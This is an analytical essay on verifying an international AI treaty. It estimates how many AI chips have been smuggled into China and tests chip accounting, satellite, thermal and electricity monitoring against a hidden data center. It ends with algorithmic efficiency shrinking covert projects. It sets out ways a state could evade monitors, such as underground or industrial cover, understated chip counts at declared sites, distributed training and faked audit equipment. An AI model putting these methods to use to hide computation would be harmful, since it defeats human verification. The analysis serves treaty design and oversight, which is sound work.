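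Chips have leaked even from the narrow part of the supply chain. American rules barred the Chinese company Huawei from having TSMC make its advanced chips, but in 2024 analysts found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor. Huawei had obtained the dies, two million or more by outside estimates, through other companies that hid its role. Each has roughly a third of an H100's peak performance, so two million would equal about 650,000 H100e, before any losses in packaging. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made, but it did not know they were for Huawei. Accounting for chips therefore requires verifying buyers as well as output.

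China's own production lines are mainly at SMIC, a Shanghai company that uses older lithography machines. A count that covered only Taiwan and the United States would miss chips from these factories, which would be the easiest for a covert Chinese program to use.

### How a chip account would work

For each country, monitors would keep a running balance much like the one that nuclear inspectors keep for plutonium:

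missing chips = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed − chips found by inspectors.

Suppose a country starts with 1,000,000 chips, receives 400,000, and exports or destroys 80,000. It should have 1,320,000. If inspectors find 1,300,000, then 20,000 are missing.

The number of chips that already exist when tracking begins is the hardest figure to establish, because millions were sold before anyone kept records for this purpose. Monitors would need the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and the server makers, because public information would not be enough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a dataset of over 500 large AI computing systems and estimated that the dataset contained only 10 to 20 percent of those in existence.

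New chips are simpler to track because inspectors can count them one by one, as they count sealed fuel assemblies at a nuclear reactor. The count should start with finished chips, since estimates based on wafers would be too rough. Ten thousand wafers hold 600,000 dies, and if inspectors can't tell whether 70 or 72 percent of them work, they can't account for 12,000 chips. They would also have to track the rejected dies.

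Inspectors could then check data centers by sampling. If 1 percent of the chips that an owner declares are fakes, and inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one fake is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

If only 0.1 percent are fakes, the same chance of finding one requires about 3,000 checks. Each check must also establish that the chip is genuine and works. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with diverting servers to China, and accused them of staging fake equipment to deceive auditors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers when, prosecutors allege, the real ones had already gone. One defendant pleaded guilty in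 November, and another has pleaded not guilty.

Chips could also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only its built-in secret key can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip that answers within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometers away. An owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner, so the test can prove that a chip is near the server. A late or missing answer doesn't show where the chip is, but the owner of a registered chip would have to explain it. The test would not cover chips that were never registered.

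American companies disagree in public and in private about whether tracking AI chips is practical. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry association to which Nvidia belongs has called such measures potentially infeasible. In written testimony to the Senate, Nvidia's Jensen Huang described Fleet Intelligence, a new technology for detecting diverted chips, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

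Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require some way to verify whether exported AI chips have been diverted. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the act to the annual defense bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act is not yet law. A version from March leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, and periodic audits could be enough. The blogger Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that owners could move equipment before a scheduled audit. Nuclear inspectors rely on short-notice or random visits for that reason.

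None of these checks shows who is using a chip. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott cites reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A CBS News investigation, summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Remote use is often lawful today. Under a treaty, an accurate account of every chip could still miss a covert program that rented its computing power, unless the data center also checked what its customers were running.

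### How many chips have escaped export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have moved many there anyway, as Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and close to what Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. The range is a 90 percent confidence interval, but the researchers had to guess several of the inputs.

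Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first estimate starts with chips diverted from lawful trade. The researchers listed alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100e. They lowered that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median was about 530,000 H100e. The second estimate multiplies the number of gray-market sellers inside China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers, which gives a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

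Estimates of smuggling based on reported cases depend most on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have noticed between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, with a median of 25 percent, although a note in the same study puts the top of the range at 60. If the alleged cases really brought 130,000 H100 equivalents into China, the true total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, about 160,000 at 80 percent, and 1.3 million at 10 percent. The assumed rate draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured it for chips.

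The alleged cases add up to about 43 percent of the median estimate, mostly from two companies. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, but they explicitly place only $510 million worth in China. The other large case, about 111,000 H100e, is a gap in the records of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. The Justice Department is still investigating. The listed cases total about 60,000 H100e, or 9 percent of the median, if one excludes Megaspeed and counts only the Super Micro servers that prosecutors explicitly place in China, with their H100e estimated from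 their dollar value.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI also based much of its gray-market estimate on the CNAS model, so an error in that model could affect all three.

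The median stock would be large enough for a frontier training run. At the 10¹⁵ operations per second used earlier for an H100, 660,000 of them running at 40 percent of that peak for 100 days would complete

660,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is more than four times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that outside analysts estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The assumptions in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* give about three times as much computation per H100e over the same period.

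But the calculation assumes that someone has gathered all 660,000 into one networked system, and the evidence suggests that smugglers sold many of them in small lots to separate buyers. Some sellers told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips. A government could train across many sites or try to collect the chips, which would take time and involve many people.

Smuggling on this scale shows that exporters' records alone can lose track of hundreds of thousands of H100e. The smuggling also raised plenty of suspicion. Sellers in China advertise openly because selling the chips is not illegal there, and CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. A covert state program would not need to advertise, and Epoch AI notes that journalists find it much harder to learn about buyers who arrange everything internally. The share of commercial smuggling that comes to light may therefore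 overstate the chance of noticing a state that buys quietly for itself.

### What would change if both sides counted

Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that export controls are a poor test of whether chips can be tracked. Only one side enforces them, and the government of the country where the chips end up has no reason to help. Under a treaty, both sides would declare their chips and accept inspectors, and an undeclared cluster would be a violation regardless of what it was used for. Much ordinary smuggling might also end if Chinese companies could legally buy chips for declared sites.

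*AI 2040* recommends an agreement of this kind. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, describes the scheme in *Introducing Plan A*. American and Chinese auditors would work at the chip factories of both countries and their partners, and would trace existing chips through customer records. Each country would then move its chips into licensed data centers that the other could inspect. Alexander reports the project's estimate that monitors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

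The project's supplement on covert programs, as quoted by readers in online discussion, estimates that a determined China could end up with 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China began diverting chips competently a year before the agreement and that the United States carried out the plan competently. Alexander's figure leaves 1.5 percent untraced, just above the top of that range.

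The scenario has 200 million H100e, and 0.1 to 1.4 percent of that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. A reader cites 1.5 million as the supplement's median before accounting for later detection, while a project member says one branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000. Under the assumptions above, even 500,000 could complete 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The project argues that such a program would still progress slowly because it would have so little compute compared with what everyone else had before the agreement, and that the agreement would leave enough time to find it. Its members say they had different intuitions about covert programs while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain.

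The estimate also depends on how early a state prepares. Chips already smuggled into China would be an obvious source for a covert program, because no lawful owner has to account for them. A treaty could offer their present owners amnesty in return for registration. That might bring in companies that want to use the chips openly, but it would do less to persuade a government that had collected them for a secret program. Joint counting therefore works well against commercial smuggling but less well against deliberate concealment by a state, particularly one that also runs its own chip factories.

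### Missing plutonium

Nuclear accounts don't balance perfectly either. Inspectors call the difference between the amount expected from the records and the amount they measure "material unaccounted for". At plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, this difference is rarely zero, because instruments are imprecise and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters or leaves with the waste.

Larger plants have larger discrepancies. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has a planned output of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. For this kind of plant, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 percent, which is

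0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities. That is one standard deviation, a measure of the typical error. If inspectors want a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times as large. A yearly balance alone would then be reliable only for losses of at least 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

Real plants have had discrepancies on this scale. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that 206 kilograms of plutonium were missing from the accounts of its Tokai reprocessing plant, about 3 percent of what the plant had separated in 25 years. It later explained all but 59 kilograms. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked a solution containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium into a sealed room, and operators took months to notice. There is no sign that anyone diverted plutonium in either case.

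By this standard, losing track of 1 or 1.5 percent of the world's chips would not be unusually bad. Chip inspectors would even have an advantage, since separate objects should be possible to count exactly, and a shortfall of 20,000 chips couldn't be explained by material left in a plant's pipes, as a plutonium shortfall can. But besides accounting for material, nuclear inspectors use cameras, seals and regular visits at a small number of known plants, which make it hard to remove plutonium unnoticed. Chips are spread across many more sites, and their owners can lawfully resell them. The 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed's sites were 37 percent of its known imports, and a year after reporters described the gap, investigators have not publicly established where they went.

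## Whether power use and buildings give a hidden data center away

Chips that disappear in transit are useful to a covert program only once they are running. Running thousands of them takes a building, a large supply of electricity and a way to remove heat, and much of this infrastructure is visible from satellites. Analysts have used public satellite images to measure some of the world's largest AI data centers, but they usually knew where to look, and the owners had little reason to hide the sites.

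### What a satellite can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to follow a data center from bare ground to operation. It covers hyperscale sites, which it defines as having a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Many are the size of tens to hundreds of football fields.

Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add outer walls and a roof, which hides the chips from view. An analyst can learn the most about what will go inside from the foundations, because their layout can show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans to install.

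A large site usually has a substation, which lowers the voltage of electricity from the grid. From above, it looks like a flat concrete lot with transformers and thin steel frames, and sharp images also show the power lines and towers that lead to it. Some sites generate their own power with gas turbines, recognizable by their round exhaust stacks. Backup diesel generators look like plain containers in rows along the walls of the main hall.

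Cooling equipment is the best clue to how much power the site uses. Cooling towers have large round fans that are easy to see from above, while air-cooled chillers look like boxes with many smaller fans. Most of these features are visible in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground, but the small fans are visible only if each pixel covers less than 30 centimeters.

None of this equipment is unique to AI, or even to data centers, so an analyst relies on the combination. A huge flat-roofed building is probably a warehouse if it has trucks and loading bays, and probably a data center if it has a substation, rows of generators and a field of chillers. The combination also varies. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors, water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and the power plant may be many miles away.

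### What open-source analysts have measured

The Federation of American Scientists tested these methods on two sites. In October 2024 Khazna, an Emirati company, announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman. An image from five months earlier shows two fenced construction yards on the land, but not what they were for. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days before that report shows parts of the foundation still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but it also moved its target date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

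The other site was Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee. Images show three substations. The local utility had published a satellite picture that labeled two of them with their capacities, 8 and 150 megawatts. The third is about as large as the 150-megawatt one, which suggests it has the same capacity, and the utility's plans confirm this. The estimate was accurate partly because the utility had labeled the equipment.

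Images also exposed a breach of the rules in Memphis. In 2024 xAI applied to run 15 temporary gas turbines there, but by April 2025 photographs from a chartered airplane showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Satellite images could also have shown all 35, and a foreign government would have to rely on them because it could not charter a plane over a suspect site in a rival's territory.

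Epoch AI runs a broader survey, the Frontier Data Centers database, which covered more than a dozen sites when it opened in November 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how it works:

1. The researchers find candidates through news, rumors and existing lists of data centers.
2. They collect building permits and other local documents, along with satellite images from several dates.
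3. They count the cooling units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of each unit.
4. A model converts these measurements into an amount of heat removed, and so into the site's power use.
5. From the power they estimate the number of chips and the cost.

Estimating power from the fans is imprecise because the images don't show how fast the fans turn. The true cooling capacity can be twice the model's estimate or half of it. For Colossus, the method gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

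An error this large matters a great deal to anyone using images to check a chip count. If each H100 accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, an estimate of 300 megawatts implies 214,000 chips. With a factor of two either way, the site could hold anything from 107,000 to 428,000. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the uncertainty about computing power is larger still. Satellite images can confirm that a declared site is roughly as large as its owner says, but they can't show that 5 percent of its chips are missing.

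In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. This is a poor guide to how often a search succeeds, because the small nonprofit had chosen to start with the biggest American sites, and most of the other 85 percent was not hidden. But some of the omissions would matter in a real search. Epoch AI says it may miss obscure sites that nobody has reported, and that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. Some Amazon designs show no clear cooling equipment. Part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, which 404 Media puts at 691 megawatts, consists of weatherproof tents. Even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who is using it, because AI companies sometimes rent computing power under secret agreements.

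### Sites that weren't hiding

The sites in both surveys had press releases, permits or owners who discussed them publicly. Epoch AI's count of 110,000 working chips at Colossus 2, xAI's next cluster, relies partly on posts by Elon Musk. A state with a covert program would publish no permits, and it could design its sites to evade analysts by placing equipment indoors or copying the look of another industry.

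The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images better for following the construction of data centers than for finding them or watching them run. It warns that even hyperscale buildings may look too generic to recognize unless analysts already know the location. Smaller data centers can occupy existing offices or factories. Automated image searches might help, but they would need many training examples and would have trouble telling data centers from other industrial buildings.

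These limits matter for the draft treaty to halt superintelligence, whose designers rate satellites and aircraft as very useful for finding a cluster of 10,000 H100s. Such a cluster draws about 14 megawatts, well below the sizes at which public surveys have worked. A 70-megawatt site could hold 50,000 H100s and still fall below Epoch AI's 100-megawatt mark. Government satellites take sharper pictures than commercial ones, and intelligence agencies can combine these pictures with intercepted messages. Sharper pictures would help an analyst identify a chiller, but they would help less in choosing which of many thousands of plain buildings to examine.

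*The best-known public suspicion about a particular site shows that finding a large building is weak evidence of what is inside.* Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a vast military complex under construction near the Chinese capital could conceal a data center for artificial general intelligence, as well as the hardened command center he thinks it probably contains. He reviewed the public evidence as a non-specialist and found no sign of large-scale AI computing there. He adds that a government committed to such a program would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but it means that the absence of chillers and power lines can't count against his theory. Outsiders know where the site is but have no good reason to think it holds AI chips.

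### Heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. A thermal infrared camera, which records the radiation that warm objects give off, can therefore indicate whether a site is running, which an ordinary photograph rarely can. Warm walls, roofs, chillers and transformers might stand out. On March 30, 2026, the commercial company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite whose images have pixels as small as 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal images as a subject for future research, so there is no public record yet of how well they work for this purpose.

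The signal is smaller than the megawatts suggest. Ajman's planned 100 megawatts, spread over its planned footprint of 100,000 square meters, come to

100,000,000 W / 100,000 m² = 1,000 W/m²,

or about as much as the midday sun delivers to the same ground. Night images would therefore be more useful. Much of the heat also leaves in moving air or water vapor, which such a camera sees less well than a hot surface. And factories give off heat too, often at much higher temperatures.

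### Electricity for a bomb and for a model

A uranium enrichment plant uses far less power than a large AI cluster, so its electricity use is less likely to expose it. Good centrifuges need only about 29 kilowatts to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Doubling this to allow for poor machines and the rest of the plant gives about 57 kilowatts.

For the AI cluster, Epoch AI uses 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s and adds 10 percent for cooling and other overhead. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 12,500 servers:

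12,500 × 10.2 × 1.1 ≈ 140,000 kilowatts, or 140 megawatts.

Colossus uses 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips of several types, which is close to this rate. The cluster draws about 2,500 times as much power as the centrifuge plant, or about 5,000 times as much if the centrifuges are good.

This comparison is between a modest bomb program and a large AI program. The table also includes smaller AI projects and plutonium, the other route to a bomb. A reactor that burns natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so making 8 kilograms a year requires about 22 megawatts of heat.

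| Activity | Average power or heat |
|---|---|
| Centrifuges, uranium for one bomb a year | 29 to 57 kilowatts |
| Gaseous diffusion, the same amount | 1.4 megawatts |
| Reactor, plutonium for one bomb a year | 22 megawatts of heat |
| 800 H100s, 10²⁵ FLOP in a year | 1.1 megawatts |
| 10,000 H100s, 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days | 14 megawatts |
| 40,000 H100s, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year | 56 megawatts |
| 100,000 H100s | 140 megawatts |

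In every row of the table, power use makes the AI project easier to detect than the centrifuge plant. An AI project limited to the centrifuge plant's 57 kilowatts could run about 40 H100s, which would need 19 years to complete 10²⁵ FLOP. This is the best evidence for the view that covert AI would be easier to find than covert enrichment, because foreign governments had to find the centrifuge programs in Iran, Libya and North Korea with little help from electricity use.

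Plutonium production is a closer match to a data center. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for one bomb a year gives off as much heat as roughly 16,000 H100s, and it needs cooling equipment or a river to remove that heat. Syria's reactor at Al Kibar was roughly this kind of reactor, but Israel bombed it before it started up, so nobody learned whether its heat would have exposed it.

A state can also make an AI program's power use less conspicuous by training more slowly. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP draws about 14 megawatts if it is completed in a month, but only about 1.1 megawatts if it is spread over a year. The largest runs since 2024 have needed about 50 times as much computation, so one of them would still draw about 56 megawatts over a year.

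More efficient chips also reduce the power use that could reveal a hidden data center. Epoch AI assumes that AI hardware becomes 40 percent more energy efficient each year. At that rate, the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need about 51 megawatts after three years and 26 after five. A covert program benefits only if it can get the newer chips, which a chip-tracking system would also count most carefully.

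A site built for an all-out national effort would be too large to hide for long, although a state might hide what it was for. Epoch AI calculates that the United States could gather the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027 and use them for a single training run, which would require 7.4 gigawatts of power. New York City uses 5.7 gigawatts on average.

### Why a large draw isn't a signature

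A foreign government that learns a site uses 140 megawatts has a reason to look further, but it has not identified a forbidden AI cluster. Many lawful data centers use more than 100 megawatts, and large steelworks with electric furnaces can too. An aluminum smelter that makes 300,000 tonnes a year, at about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, draws around 480 megawatts.

A large data center's power use is much harder to notice in a large country than in a small one. China uses more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 1,140 gigawatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would add about one part in 8,000, far too little to notice in national statistics. In a country that uses 20 terawatt-hours a year, the same cluster would raise consumption by 6 percent, and the grid might need new lines and power stations. Monitoring electricity use is therefore a good safeguard against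 a secret frontier program in a small state, but a weak one against the two governments that most writers worry about.

Detailed records of power use would reveal more than totals. A smelter draws steady power day and night, an arc furnace's demand jumps as workers melt each batch of scrap, and a data center that serves customers uses more power when they are awake. A training run may produce rapid swings when thousands of chips pause together to exchange data. But these records belong to the grid operator, which in China is a state company, and a data center's owner can smooth its demand with batteries.

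*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, an online proposal that its author calls very raw, would combine public data on electricity, water, hiring and satellite images to reveal hidden construction or training. Combining sources is sensible because a data center differs from a steelworks in much more than power use. But most of the sources it lists are American, including federal energy and water agencies. Such sources would help most in a country that already publishes a lot of data, and a government that wanted to hide a program could falsify its own statistics.

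### Underground sites and industrial cover

A state could put a data center inside a mountain, as Iran did with its enrichment plant at Fordow. The rock would hide the building, but the digging would produce spoil and traffic, and the data center would still have to shed its heat. Carrying away 140 megawatts in air that warms by 20 degrees Celsius would take about 5,800 cubic meters of air every second, so a large cluster would need a series of big vents or a great deal of water. Fordow's centrifuges had no comparable problem, so going underground hides an enrichment plant better than it hides a frontier AI cluster. A cluster of a few hundred chips, though, would be no harder to cool than many ordinary basement server rooms.

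A covert data center could be hidden in an industrial site that already uses a lot of power. Online discussions often suggest a converted steelworks, which has a substation and a reason to use hundreds of megawatts, and so would not need conspicuous new power lines. But if the plant stopped making steel, its furnaces would go cold, scrap would stop arriving, and finished steel would stop leaving. If it kept making steel and ran the chips as well, it would use more power than its steel production could explain. An inspector with the plant's accounts could see either discrepancy, and a thermal satellite might detect the cold furnaces, but an analyst would first have to suspect that particular steelworks.

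A declared data center is the best industrial cover for a hidden one. If a state declares a 300-megawatt site but understates the number of chips it holds by a third, there is no suspicious building to find, and satellites can't measure the difference.

### Many small sites

Distributed training tries to avoid the problem of power altogether. In an ordinary training run, every chip works on a different part of the data, and the chips combine the changes they want to make to the model after each step, which may take some seconds. This requires fast links. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. If several sites exchange that much every 20 seconds, each needs a connection of about

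2 × 10¹² × 8 / 20 = 8 × 10¹¹ bits per second,

or 800 gigabits per second. Dedicated optical fiber can carry this, but an ordinary internet connection can't. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method in which each group of chips works alone for about 500 steps before the groups combine their results. The connection can then be 500 times slower, or about 1.6 gigabits per second. With eight groups, their models turned out as good as those from ordinary training, but the largest had only 400 million parameters.

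Companies already train leading models at more than one site. Google used several data centers for the largest version of its Gemini model in 2023, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5, released in 2025. Microsoft has since begun to link huge sites in Wisconsin and Georgia. These projects use a few large data centers with excellent network connections, which shows that a state could divide a frontier training run among several conspicuous sites.

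Training runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of their time computing, compared with 96 percent when all the machines were in the United States, so distance reduced the useful work by roughly a seventh. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B reported a run with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which comes to nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

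A state could do better than these groups, because it can lay its own fiber and install identical equipment at every site. But no one has publicly trained a frontier model over dozens of small sites, so the 30 percent extra cost that Scher and Thiergart assume is untested. The largest public experiments suggest that slow connections reduce performance by a tolerable amount at the scale tested, but they don't show whether this holds for a run a thousand times larger.

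Splitting a program also gives investigators more places to find. Suppose that each of 20 sites has a 5 percent chance of discovery, a figure invented for illustration, and that the chances are independent. The chance that investigators find at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

The sites must also stay in contact, so finding one may lead to others. But if the sites are identical, a disguise that works at one may work at all of them, and the true chance of finding at least one could be closer to 5 percent than to 64.

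For now, distributed training weakens the evidence from buildings and power use but does not eliminate it. A frontier training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over a year needs 56 megawatts, or about 3 megawatts per site if it is divided among 20 sites. No one has shown that satellites can find sites of that size.

### The program under the dam

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project imagines a covert Chinese program in a data center under a hydroelectric dam. A dam would solve several of the problems above. It generates power on site, so no new power lines need to cross the countryside, and it has cold water and a large mass of concrete.

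The covert project's power use and waste heat would also be hard to notice at a large dam. In one branch of the scenario, the project has 500,000 H100e, which would draw about 700 megawatts if they were actual H100s and less if they were newer chips. Seven hundred megawatts is about 3 percent of the capacity of China's Three Gorges Dam, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that much power was being diverted or a turbine was under repair. The waste heat would warm a river as large as the Yangtze by about a hundredth of a degree. Both signs would be much easier to notice at a small dam.

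The scenario nevertheless predicts that the program would probably fail, mainly because it would have too little computing power. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents (H100e) are used for AI research, so the covert program has around half a percent as much computing power as open research. It could try to catch up by copying better training methods from elsewhere. One member of the scenario's team says this is a main reason their plan would slow research into methods while letting AI advance through more computing power, which a covert program can't copy.

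They also expect investigators to find the program eventually. In the scenario, by 2040, lie detectors and ways to check computations without revealing secrets have made everyone confident that no covert project exists. Neither technology works well enough for this today. The same member thinks a project that size would very likely be discovered even without these technologies, but is less sure.

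The argument about computing power depends on everyone else having plenty of it. In AI Futures Project discussions, an author says a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under their plan, but accepts that it might gain a decisive one if the world had dismantled its chip factories instead. The hidden researchers could spend a decade improving their methods while nobody else had the machines to compete. A reader who prefers dismantling the factories puts the chance that spies would uncover such a project at over 70 percent, and expects its owner to be bombed. That figure is a guess, and it assumes detection by spies rather than by satellites observing the dam.

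## Whether rising efficiency shrinks a covert project below notice

Evidence from chips, buildings and power helps investigators only while a covert project needs thousands of chips, and better training methods keep lowering that number. If this continued for long enough, a project that now needs a large data center would fit in a basement. How soon that could happen depends on how fast the number falls, which nobody has measured well, and on which AI capabilities other governments fear.

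### Better methods and better chips

Better chips perform the same number of FLOP faster or with less electricity, while better algorithms need fewer FLOP to reach the same capability. The two gains multiply. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year and chips do 40 percent more work per watt, the electricity needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. A covert project has to obtain the new chips, but it may be able to learn the new algorithms from a published paper.

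If the computation needed falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ.

Almost everything in the argument about shrinking projects depends on g.

### Three estimates of the rate

The oldest of the three estimates is that efficiency rises about threefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from, and let both count for more each year as methods improved. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which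 a model learns from a large body of text, and not later stages such as training it to reason.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is how much capability rises with computation and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values are Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which give a factor of about 6.

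The weak point is k, which the researchers had to estimate from models that differ in size but share a training recipe. They had only 12, from three generations of Meta's Llama. Two generations imply that efficiency rises by a factor of 4 or 5 a year, and the third implies a factor of 20. They are suspicious of the third but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

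Aaron Scher, one of the designers of the draft treaty to halt superintelligence, got much higher figures in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the training computation used to reach it, and fitted a trend line to them. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted toward the levels he trusts most. His own estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

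Unlike the other two, Scher measured how quickly the computation needed to repeat a known capability falls. A developer repeating a capability knows that it is possible, and can often train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger one's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation. That 3 percent doesn't include the computation used to train the larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled.

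Differences between companies can also look like progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the computation. Treated as a trend, that gap would imply a 240-million-fold improvement a year. Scher's individual trend lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion under his post, critics added that newer models may be tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models need less computation in training partly because they use more when they answer. One critic who called the method unreliable still expected the computation needed for a given capability level to fall about 13-fold within a year, close to Scher's forecast of 20-fold.

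Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that efficiency rises about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. It was written by someone who worked on some of the earlier estimates and thinks the evidence for all of them is poor. A rate of several-fold a year is reasonably well supported, but the difference between 3-fold and 16-fold changes the outlook for monitoring by years.

### From 40,000 chips to 80

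Consider a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when an agreement begins, roughly the outside estimate for Grok 4. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is 500 times lower. The time until the same capability fits under the limit is

t = ln(500) / ln(g).

A year-long run would need about 40,000 H100s at the start but only about 80 at the limit. Those 80 would draw some 112 kilowatts, about twice as much as the small centrifuge plant in the earlier comparison. The table shows how many years pass before a year-long run needs no more than a given number of chips.

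| Computation needed falls each year by a factor of | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 80 H100s (10²⁴ FLOP) | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

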